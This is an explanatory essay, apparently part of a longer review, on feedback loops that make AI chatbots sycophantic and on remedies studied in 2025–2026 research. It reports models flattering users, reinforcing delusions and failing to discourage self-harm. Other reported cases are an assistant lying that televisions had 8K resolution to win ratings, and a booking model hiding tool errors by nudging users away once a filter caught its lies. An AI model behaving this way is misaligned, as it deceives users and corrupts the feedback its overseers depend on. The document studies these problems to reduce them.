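The labels were also rough. When people checked a sample, they confirmed only 61% of the labels that marked a behaviour as present. The widely reported finding that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic also relies on a broad definition, which includes messages that just summarise what the user said. Such summaries can be a normal way to show understanding. Jared Moore, who led the study, cautiously told Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots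 "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used messages from 19 people in the same project to estimate how strongly each party influenced the other. In the statistical model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with each turn. If another delusional message arrives before the influence of the first has faded, their influences add up. The strengths in the table are in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

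| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average accumulated strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next message, but that effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's effect on itself, since its earlier delusional messages made later ones more likely. In the small model, this would correspond to a low δ within a chat, meaning that the excess persists for many turns even if the user does little to renew it.

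The statistical model fitted the messages significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. This is the best evidence so far that influence runs both ways in such conversations, but it doesn't prove causation. After a sleepless night, for example, a man might write a series of delusional messages. If the chatbot echoes the first, its reply will help predict the second, even if he would have written the second anyway. Mehta and colleagues also studied only people who had become deluded, so we can't use their estimates to judge how often the loop develops in other people.

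Newer models do better on the same conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave them 589 conversation histories from 18 of these people and scored the next reply. The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, in 86% of the scored replies. GPT-5.4 did so in 16%. But the researchers had picked these stretches because the original chatbots behaved badly in them, so almost any second attempt would look better. A fairer baseline is the 50% rate they found when they ran GPT-4o again. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed these behaviours in 64% of its replies.

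Long histories made some behaviours worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30% of the time with the standard history and 41% when the history went back another 350 messages. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found a similar pattern with nine chatbots and simulated vulnerable users. Risk typically built up over several turns instead of appearing in a single terrible reply. *DelusionEval* can't measure the whole loop, however, because it scored each new reply and then discarded it, so no user reacted to it.

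### Where the comparison with human pairs fails

Unlike a person in a human pair, a model interacts with many users. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so in training α is close to zero for any one of them. But the loop can still run through the average user. If being flattered makes most users reward flattery more, their combined ratings can push the model across the threshold.

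Averaging across users can also keep the loop small. If γ is 0.15 for 2% of users and zero for everyone else, the average is 0.003, far below the threshold of about 0.133 in the example. This protection fails if the model can identify the 2% and treat them differently, as the model in Williams's simulations learned to do. It also doesn't apply to loops that run within a chat or through stored memory.

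A second difference is that people have reasons to stop agreeing that a model doesn't. A friend who hears about the sock business for the tenth time may get bored, want to talk about her own job or worry about being blamed if it fails. Any of these would raise δ. The mother in the coercion cycle has similar limits, because she loses something each time she gives in. But a user can reset a model that has no stored memory by starting a new chat, which isn't possible with a friend.

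A developer also stands between the user and the model, and can decide how much users' ratings count or rewrite the model's instructions, as OpenAI did in April 2025. No one decides for the mother how much her son's screaming will affect her tomorrow. But the developer may be learning from users as well. If a company launches the versions that people like and the launches succeed, users' approval can reinforce the company's decisions. The company and its users might then resemble a human dyad more closely than the model and its user do, because the company and its users can both learn from consequences. There is little evidence for this beyond OpenAI's own account.

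A two-party model also leaves out everyone else the user knows. *Teacher Knows It Best* adds them by simulating a network of people who each talk to a chatbot and are drawn towards their acquaintances' beliefs. Without intervention, the people in the network stayed deluded. They recovered when a small number of well-connected people steadily moved towards the truth and the others followed. The result depends on these well-connected people ignoring all social pressure, which real friends and relatives rarely do. The simulation still shows why a user with blunt friends might have a higher η than one who talks mainly to a chatbot.

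### Choosing between assistants

Users can also make flattery more common through selection, by switching assistants, even if no model changes. Suppose one assistant is plain and another flatters. Each month, 5% of the plain assistant's users move to the flattering one, and 3% of the flattering assistant's users move the other way. Whatever the initial split, the flattering assistant will eventually have 62.5% of the users.

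The evidence on what people would choose is mixed. In the study by Ibrahim's group, the agreeing assistant was the most popular of the three. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that its 1,500 participants considered an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. Ibrahim's participants were choosing an assistant to talk to about personal matters, while those in the other study wanted help with decisions such as how to invest money.

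Users also differ in how much they like sycophancy. In the online discussions analysed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, about 10% expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour. About 1% reported a loss of trust, because they learned nothing from an assistant that praised everything. People who post about the subject aren't typical users, but even a modest difference in taste could lead people to choose different assistants.

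Splitting users between assistants could turn a loop that settles into one that grows. Suppose γ is 0.2 for half of users and zero for the other half, with the other numbers as before. If they all share one assistant, the average γ is 0.1 and the training loop settles. If the first half move to their own assistant, its γ is 0.2, αγ is 0.06 and its flattery grows. The users haven't changed, but this assistant no longer gets ratings from people who are indifferent to flattery.

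There is little sign of this in the market so far. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. That comparison covered only first replies to messages about economic and social decisions, so it would probably miss an assistant that became more flattering only in long personal conversations.

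## Changing the training signal to reduce flattery

In the small model of the loop, developers can stop flattery from growing by reducing α, the users' effect on the model, or by raising δ, the share of excess agreement that disappears each round. In the example where αγ was 0.045 and the threshold was 0.04, cutting α by an eighth would have been enough. Nobody knows these numbers for a real assistant, so developers have to try a remedy and measure its effect on flattery, accuracy, warmth and users' approval.

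### Giving users' approval less weight

The most direct way to reduce α in training is to make users' ratings count for less. In the invented example about OpenAI's April 2025 update, an agreeing answer scored 0.3 lower than a critical one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a share w of the weight, the agreeing answer's overall advantage is

0.5w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.8w − 0.3

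This is zero when w is 0.375. Training reduces agreement if w is smaller and increases it if w is larger.

The safe share probably depends on the subject, because people are likely to enjoy agreement more when they ask about a quarrel with a sister than about a tax form. If the agreeing answer's advantage on the thumbs signal is 1.5 for quarrels, the safe share falls to about 17%. A developer who uses one weight for every subject could discourage flattery about taxes while still rewarding it about family quarrels. Developers also learn about broken code and unhelpful refusals from ratings, and a lower weight loses some of that information.

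After restoring the earlier GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it trained against sycophancy directly by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal, according to the model's system card. On OpenAI's own test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements of live use, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

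These are large reductions, but OpenAI designed both the training score and the test, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what OpenAI's scoring detects. Some users also disliked the change. Anderson and colleagues point out that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that would stop preference training from making a model more sycophantic. Let A be the average of e^(reward/β) among the old model's agreeing answers, and C the same average among its correcting answers. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by A/C. The penalty is

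λ = max(0, β · ln(A/C))

and the developer subtracts it from the reward of every answer that endorses a user's false belief. (As before, a small β means heavy training.) Subtracting λ divides the odds of agreeing by e^(λ/β), which equals A/C, so the model ends up agreeing as often as it did before training. If A/C is below 1, training already makes corrections more common and the penalty is zero.

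If the business plans in the earlier example are all unsound and raters still prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the penalty is 0.405. This equals the whole gap in scores, so at β = 0.1, agreement stays at 20% instead of rising to 94%. In the example where one correction in twenty was outstanding, the penalty is 0.68 at β = 10 and zero at β = 1.

The penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing answer by the same amount, so training can still favour a clear answer over a muddled one. Among policies that agree with false beliefs no more than the old model did, the penalised policy is closest to the one ordinary training would have produced.

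Under heavy training, though, small errors in the penalty have large effects. At β = 0.1, a penalty that is 0.1 too low lets agreement rise from 20% to 40%, and one 0.1 too high cuts it to 8%. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would also take too much computation. Shapira and colleagues therefore describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty would be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

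The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Another language model could judge each answer, or a probe could estimate agreement from the model's internal activity. Both make mistakes, especially when an answer supports the user by leaving something out. For example, it's unclear whether telling the man with the socks that "only you know your customers" counts as agreement. A model trained against the detector may learn to express agreement in phrasing the detector misses.

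Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement score from the reward and got less sycophantic answers from best-of-N sampling. That result supports the general idea, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit of preference training a developer would lose. The penalty also only prevents sycophancy from increasing. In the open models that Yang's group tested, most of the sycophancy in personal advice had appeared during instruction tuning, and the penalty would not remove it.

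### Asking for ratings after the outcome

A user who rates advice straight away is rating a prediction of how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction by sounding optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried delaying the rating until the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome. (RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

The main test simulated shopping. A larger language model played a customer who had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and could learn about the three products only by asking the assistant. In ordinary training, the customer rated each conversation as soon as it ended, while in hindsight training it first learned whether the purchase met its requirement. With immediate ratings, the assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Its ratings rose during training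 while the customers' results got worse.

The researchers then tested the finished assistants with 200 people, half using each version. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The outcome score is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
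|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people's immediate ratings of this honest assistant were only slightly lower than their ratings of one that misled them. A/B tests that rely on immediate ratings may therefore fail to detect that an assistant is misleading people.

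Simulated outcomes can reduce flattery even if they are imperfect. A language model might forecast a sock business's results poorly, but the assistant can't improve the forecast by praising the founder's courage, so it has no incentive to exaggerate. It may still learn to give bad advice if the forecasts are wrong.

Shopping is an easy case because the customer finds out at once whether the television has 8K resolution, while advice about a marriage or a resignation may take years to judge. Ratings given in hindsight can also come too early. When simulated users in the study by Williams and colleagues gave higher ratings after enjoying a risk such as smoking, they had experienced the pleasure but not the later harm. In the shopping trial, people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so they would not have lowered it for an assistant that had talked them out of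 a good purchase.

Training changed sycophancy only slightly outside shopping. On a standard test where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the hindsight version 0.667.

### Training for the same answer whatever the user thinks

Consistency training doesn't use ratings. The developer records a model's answer to a plain question, adds a sentence to the question in which the user favours a wrong answer, and trains the model to respond as it did to the plain question. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. One trains the model to produce the same words, and the other trains it to have the same activations (the numbers a network computes as it reads) just before it answers.

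The table compares these with two alternatives. One is direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. The other trains a model to imitate answers written by an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. "Resists" is the percentage of questions from the MMLU exam on which the model didn't pick the user's wrong suggestion. "Accuracy" is the percentage it got right on the same exam when the user suggested nothing.

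| Training | Gemini 2.5 Flash: resists | Accuracy | Gemma 3 27B: resists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 81.4 |
| Same words | 89.2 | 89.1 | 79.5 | 82.3 |
| Same activations | 86.7 | 87.8 | 80.1 | 83.3 |
| Preference pairs | 73.0 | 89.6 | 72.5 | 82.9 |
| Older model's answers | 81.4 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 79.7 |

Training Gemma to respond with the same words whether or not the user stated an opinion cut its sycophantic answers by more than a third and slightly raised its accuracy. Gemini, a commercial model that was already fairly resistant to sycophancy, improved less and lost about a point of accuracy. Remedies that work on small models can evidently harm larger ones, since training on preference pairs nearly doubled Gemini's sycophancy even though the preferred answers were the ones it gave when the user stated no opinion.

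Consistency training relies on the model giving a good answer when the user expresses no opinion. If the model flatters a poet who hasn't said what they think of their poem, this training teaches it to give the same flattery to poets who have. Personal advice is harder because it may be impossible to remove the user's view from the question. Someone can delete "I think I was right" from an account of a family quarrel, but the rest of the account still tells only their side.

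A user's opinion is sometimes evidence. A nurse who writes "I think it's B, because the patient is already taking warfarin" has given the model a reason to change its answer. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to ignore too much. They found little sign of lost knowledge after the sycophancy training, but they didn't test every way the training could go wrong.

### Steering the model from the inside

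Irpan and colleagues recorded a small model's activations as it processed a plain question, then inserted them as it processed the same question with a user's wrong suggestion added. The model then resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Sycophancy therefore depends partly on internal states that researchers can find and change.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Developers can subtract the vector while the model writes. They can also use preventative steering, which adds the vector while the model trains on data that would otherwise make it sycophantic. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training builds less of it into the weights. Developers remove the vector after training.

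Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested preventative persona steering on three open models. Training on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts) raised the targeted trait to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering, sycophancy reached only 28% in Llama 3.1 8B, but 60% and 76% in the two Qwen models. Accuracy on the MMLU exam changed by at most 2.1 points as the steering grew stronger.

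Subtracting the vector from the original models pushed sycophancy below 6%. Those models were less sycophantic to begin with because they had never trained on the sycophantic data, so the much lower rate does not by itself show that subtraction worked better on them.

Preventative steering against sycophancy also changed how readily the models complied with unsafe requests, but not in a consistent direction. In the larger Qwen model, unsafe compliance rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while the score for harmful answers on another fell from 67% to 61%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of these differences may be noise. A developer who tested only sycophancy and exam accuracy would have missed these changes.

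A developer may not need a vector made for sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used vectors for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of these were 68% as effective as a purpose-made vector at reducing the leaning towards sycophantic answers in a Gemma model, and 98% as effective in a Qwen model. A sceptical model might start doubting true claims. The sceptic and judge vectors introduced no errors on 16 facts, but this is a very small check, and their effect on general ability is unknown.

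The same kind of direction can help with monitoring. Developers could use one to screen training data, as Yang's group did, and remove any examples that trigger sycophantic activity, though the benefit of removing them is untested.

### Filtering out the bad conversations

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies for the harmful behavior that their simulated users rewarded. They first mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot remained about as harmful. It did score better on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

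Their other remedy used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried filtering with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits did not add up when versions were combined.

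In the booking conversations, filtering led the model to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, which the filter could catch, and to discourage users from booking instead. For example, if the model tells a traveller that the weather in New York is terrible, the traveller may never learn that the booking tool was broken. The filter missed many of these responses, even though the researchers had shown it the tool's error and explicitly told it that hiding errors from users was deceptive.

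In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the obvious harm. The model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. Each may have looked acceptable on its own, but they all rewarded the model for shifting its behaviour in the same direction.

### What extinction would predict

The training formula predicts that removing the reward for flattery, so that agreeing and correcting answers earn the same reward, would leave the odds of agreeing unchanged. A model that had already learned to agree 94% of the time would keep doing so. This differs from extinction in animals, where a pigeon that no longer gets food for pecking eventually stops. To bring the model back to agreeing 20% of the time at β = 0.1, raters would have to prefer correction 60% of the time. Researchers could test this by further training two copies of a sycophantic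 model, one with equal rewards and one with rewards for correction.

Behaviour analysts often combine extinction with reward for an acceptable alternative. The booking simulation lacked such an alternative, because users punished the model for mentioning the error and the filter removed its lies. Nudging people away from the trip was one of the few ways left to get a good rating. If this explains the nudging, it should decline when users reward an honest reply such as "the booking failed, but here is the hotel's phone number".

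Another option is to make the assistant equally warm whatever the user claims. It would be as kind to the man with the socks when he reports poor sales as when he announces that he will be rich. If praise has been reinforcing his bold announcements, he should make fewer of them once he gets the same warmth without them, though he might still talk to the assistant just as often. An experiment could compare this assistant with one that is equally warm overall but saves its warmth for users' boldest claims. If users of both make equally bold claims, then making warmth depend on boldness doesn't affect how bold their claims are.

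### Warmth, coldness and needless disagreement

It may be hard to train a model to be warm to users without agreeing with them. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses.

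On factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average, well below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's summary. The gap grew to 11 points when a user stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when a user said they were sad.

The researchers trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations as a control. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra training itself probably didn't cause the errors. But the warm style included validating language as well as empathy and informality, so the models trained on it may have learned to validate people by copying the examples. An experiment with warm rewrites that never validate a claim would separate the effect of validating language from the effect of the rest of the warm style.

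Some evidence suggests that a model can be warm without agreeing with the user. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 open models more and less agreeable personas. In some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, the agreeable personas were much more sycophantic, while in others the link was weak. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of disagreement that is "warm but honest", such as a skilled therapist's responses, but they haven't tested this.

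Making the assistant cold would be a poor solution even if its answers stayed accurate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people rated the objective assistant much lower for respect than the most sycophantic one. An assistant that seems rude may also lose users it could have helped.

Models can overcorrect by disagreeing too much, and many sycophancy tests wouldn't detect this. A model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score on a test where the user is always wrong. Suppose a remedy makes a model correct 85% of wrong users instead of 60%, but agree with only 85% of right users instead of 98%. Its overall accuracy rises from 79% to 85% if half of users are wrong, but falls from about 90% to 85% if only a fifth are. The remedy improves accuracy only if more than about a third of users are wrong.

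Irpan and colleagues reported sycophancy results only for users who suggested a wrong answer, which can't rule out this kind of overcorrection. Their experiments on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules) show that it can happen. Training for the same words cut Gemini's compliance with one set of harmful requests from 68% to 3%, but it also cut the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that Gemini answered, from 98% to 73% on one test. Developers could check for overcorrection in sycophancy training by testing each question twice, once with a user who is right and once with a user who is wrong.

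### Training for long-term well-being

The remedies so far try to make the model less agreeable without saying what it should aim for instead. Anderson and colleagues argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. In their example, a person keeps asking for reassurance about someone's mixed romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but a person who has heard it for several weeks may still be avoiding an honest look at the relationship.

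Three kinds of training signal might reduce flattery. The simplest is a score for individual answers, based on qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone consider another person's view. A more demanding option is to train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from its early part. The most demanding is to ask people about regret or progress weeks later and reward the conversations that led to better results. Only the last one measures what the company is trying to improve, so researchers would have to check that the other two predict it before relying on them.

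Measuring long-term well-being is slow and noisy. Someone's life satisfaction next month depends far more on their job, health and family than on one chat. By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 6,400 for a difference of 0.05. No company could run such an experiment for every answer, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI could use one to compare two versions of a model before choosing between them. Well-being may therefore be more practical as a test of finished models than as a reward for individual replies.

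Follow-up surveys would miss people who had stopped using the assistant, perhaps because its advice had turned out badly. They would also require companies to ask personal questions and store the answers, so Anderson and colleagues want participation to be voluntary and the data kept to a minimum.

The result also depends on what the company measures. Judging by the three-week trial by Ibrahim's group, a company would choose the agreeing assistant if it optimised for users' mood, but the neutral one if it optimised for their satisfaction with their social lives.

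Anderson and colleagues accept that training for well-being can become paternalistic, so they propose letting users choose the mode, see why the assistant disagrees and overrule it. This protects people's freedom, but those who most enjoy flattery are probably the least likely to choose a mode that challenges them. If the others switch to the well-being mode, the ordinary assistant could become more sycophantic unless the company also gives less weight to ratings of that assistant. This is the same problem as in the earlier example of users who split between two assistants.

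## Changing conversations, products and outside oversight

Users, companies and regulators can also weaken the loop without changing the model's weights. In the small model of the loop, rewording a message reduces the user's effect on the model (α), and starting a new chat removes accumulated agreement (δ). Warnings are meant to reduce the model's effect on the user (γ), and time with blunt friends should help that effect fade (η).

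### Asking instead of telling

The man with the sock business could write "I'm convinced this will work" or "Will this work?" In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how much that choice affects sycophancy. They took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten assertions of varying certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times, and two models graded the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

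Sycophancy was close to zero in answers to questions and 24 percentage points higher in answers to assertions. Among the assertions, "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than "I believe", which drew more than a plain statement.

The researchers then compared remedies. Based on their reported coefficients, telling the model not to be sycophantic cut the odds of a higher score by a factor of about 1.9. Having the model rewrite the assertion as a question before answering cut the odds by a factor of 2.6, and having a separate model do the rewriting and pass on only the question cut them by a factor of 5.4. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had little effect.

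The last rewriting method probably works best because it removes the user's opinion before the question reaches the answering model, but it can also remove important context. If the man writes that he has handed in his notice and is convinced the business will work, a rewriter might pass on only "Do sock subscription businesses succeed?" The answer would then ignore his resignation, which may be what he most needs to discuss. The 40 questions had no correct answers, so the study can't show that rewording makes answers more accurate. It also tested only single messages.

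Rewording could also change what the user learns. If an assistant gives the same answer to a bold claim and a tentative question, the user no longer gets extra praise for being bold. Nobody has tested whether users then make fewer bold claims.

### Instructions to be critical

A short instruction can remove much of a model's factual sycophancy. In *The Silicon Mirror* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 gave sycophantic answers to 9.6% of 437 questions designed to mislead it. An instruction to be truthful cut this to 2.1%, and a more elaborate system of controls cut it to 1.4%. The elaborate system prevented about three more sycophantic answers than the instruction did, so it added little for this model.

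*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, also found that simple instructions worked well. On its scale, a clean refusal scores 1. The average was 2.21 with no added instruction, 1.16 with a simple one and 1.42 with a "protocol" version. Even without an instruction, the models challenged 88% of the prompts, but often in a validating tone, which a test that only counted challenges would have missed.

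Such instructions can also make a model give uncertain answers to questions it would otherwise answer correctly. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek with users who stated a wrong belief. An instruction against sycophancy reduced the rate at which correct answers became wrong ones by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning mode switched off, DeepSeek and Doubao moved from correct answers to uncertain ones at rates of 21.8% and 20.9%. An uncertain answer avoids endorsing the user's mistake but still leaves them without the correct answer.

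In *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?*, Coirault (2026) reported in October that researchers had curbed chatbots' habit of opening replies with "excellent question". Such phrases are easy to count, but an assistant could stop using them and still agree with everything. In a study from the same month, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found and pruned a tiny set of weights that supports sycophancy in open models. They warn that reducing sycophancy may make a model less responsive to context in general, because the model takes up a user's claims in much the same way as other new information, so an assistant that gives less weight to the man's optimism might also give less weight to his sales figures.

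Asking for honesty in the middle of a conversation seems to have only a brief effect. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) had simulated users present delusional claims to several models. A model explicitly disagreed when it was told at the fourth turn to be honest, and also when it was asked to assess its own behaviour. But it affirmed the claims again within a few turns of the user returning to them. The model criticised the same claims correctly when it was shown them outside the conversation.

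The samples were small, and most of the tests used one model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Luthra suggests, but hasn't tested, that a brief correction can't outweigh all the validating replies already in the chat. This fits the finding by Mehta's group that a chatbot's delusional messages make its own later ones more likely.

### Starting again with a clean context

In Shnaidman's tests, deleting only the user's more insistent messages helped much less than deleting all the pressure. In the five combinations of model and question set where the pressure left a large effect, the model gave the wrong answer 46 percentage points more probability than in a clean chat. Removing the most insistent message reduced this gap to 41 points, and also removing the moderately insistent one reduced it to 28. The effect disappeared only when every message that pushed the wrong answer was removed.

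Good evidence can help even if the old messages stay in the chat. When Shnaidman added trusted information to the chat, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. That information came from the test's answer key, so the figure shows what a perfect source could do. Still, the man with the socks might get a better answer by pasting in his sales figures than by asking the assistant to be honest.

He could also open a new chat and ask about the business as a question, without saying that the idea is his. This would combine the two best-supported remedies, but he would have to want a second opinion.

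Starting a new conversation discards any signs of trouble in the old one. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with a simulated vulnerable user. According to 404 Media, the models that scored higher on safety became more cautious as the conversations went on. With weeks of increasingly strange messages in its context, a safer model may detect a crisis that it would miss in a single odd question. For these models, clearing the chat could remove caution as well as flattery.

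### What the product remembers

An assistant with memory can carry agreement into new chats, so the most obvious product control is a switch that turns memory off. *PersistBench* tested five models and found that turning memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all of them, but about 30% of the answers still failed. Some of those failures may have been chance agreement counted as sycophancy, because the model that judged the answers could see the stored memories even when the tested model couldn't.

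Companies can also change what the memory stores. *Recalling Too Well* tested models with invented users who had expressed a misconception or a questionable moral view in an earlier chat. It measured how often a model switched from an answer it got right without context to the one the user favoured. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it could read the old chat. With commercial memory systems, the rate was 18.1% for Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0. The rates on science questions stayed below 4%.

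The table shows what happened when the researchers changed Mem0. The last column is accuracy on a separate test of recalling facts from long conversations.

| Change to Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral questions | Sycophancy on science questions | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warns the model that memories may be mere opinions | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Also extracts memories from the assistant's messages | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
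| Stores a summary of the conversation instead | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as short as ordinary memories, so extra length doesn't explain the improvement. They recorded what both parties had said, including the assistant's objections. But nothing reconciled new information with old, so contradictions might build up over months of use. When the system extracted the assistant's messages, it often recorded the assistant's correction as part of the user's own opinion.

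With the memory system Mem0, later sycophancy depended far more on whether the user admitted a mistake than on whether the assistant pointed it out. When the assistant criticised the user's view and the user held firm, later sycophancy on moral questions was 42.1%, about the same as when the assistant had been supportive. It was 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism. A retraction works better with Mem0 than within a single chat, probably because a memory system can leave the false claim out of the note it saves.

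Products could therefore let users read and correct their profiles. The man could delete "likes encouragement" or add that sales have been poor. But the people most at risk are those who don't know they are wrong, and they have no reason to correct their profiles.

### Breaks, referrals and warnings

In August 2025 OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users reminders to take a break during long sessions. A reminder can interrupt a session, but the assistant will be just as agreeable when the user comes back. The break may help more if the user spends it with somebody who disagrees with them.

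Most people would never see a reminder set to appear after several hours. Even the heaviest user in the month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI averaged less than half an hour a day. Reminders could reach people like the patient described by Treuer and Incze, who used a chatbot for several hours a day, but it is unclear whether they would help, since a pop-up is easy to dismiss. A company could test this by showing reminders to a random half of its heavy users and comparing how much each half uses the app over the next few months.

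Referring users to other people is meant to bring in someone who can interrupt the loop. The timing and tone of the referral probably matter. In *Tool or Companion?*, a viewpoint article without new data, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) quote a user who showed strong emotion to an AI and felt rejected when its safety rules took over. For this user, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people." In behaviour-analytic terms, an abrupt helpline script might punish opening up, so that the user says less next time. Some users also share ways to get around the restrictions.

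Some evidence suggests that people would accept a referral. Maurich Novelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which people often rated AI replies as more empathic than human ones but generally preferred to receive empathy from a human. They argue that companies should present chatbots as tools that support human care rather than as companions, and should make sure users understand their limits. An assistant could suggest that the woman who can't sleep call her friend and help her work out what to say.

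Warnings are meant to make users discount what the assistant tells them, which is hard if they can't see which parts to discount. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* notes that participants in experiments by Cheng's group rated flattering and unflattering assistants as equally objective. In the same article, Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, says users know that models flatter them but don't realise that this makes them more self-centred. Chandra and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, and found that even this user can be misled.

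A reminder that the assistant is a machine probably wouldn't help much, since labelling replies as AI-written didn't weaken their effect in Cheng's experiments. A warning specific to the conversation might be more useful. When a user tells the assistant about a quarrel, for example, it could say that it has heard only one side and ask how the other person would describe what happened. This doesn't require the user to know anything about sycophancy.

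### The protest over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend or a creative partner. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. It also made GPT-5 warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question", and said that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

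The protest looks somewhat like the anger of Verplanck's subjects when their friends stopped agreeing with them. Users probably lost some agreement, because *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an independent audit, found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in ChatGPT itself. If this was extinction, complaints would surge and then decline.

But users also lost a familiar writing style, working routines and the freedom to choose a model, all without warning. People also complain when companies remove features from software that doesn't flatter them. To show that users were angry because they had lost a model that agreed with them, OpenAI would have to check whether the users GPT-4o had flattered most were the most likely to complain, after controlling for how much they had used it.

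The end of the first protest looks more like the coercion cycle. Users complained and got the model back, and giving it back relieved the pressure on OpenAI. If both sides had learned from this, we would expect users to protest sooner the next time and OpenAI to give in sooner. Users did protest again in 2026, but OpenAI did not give in.

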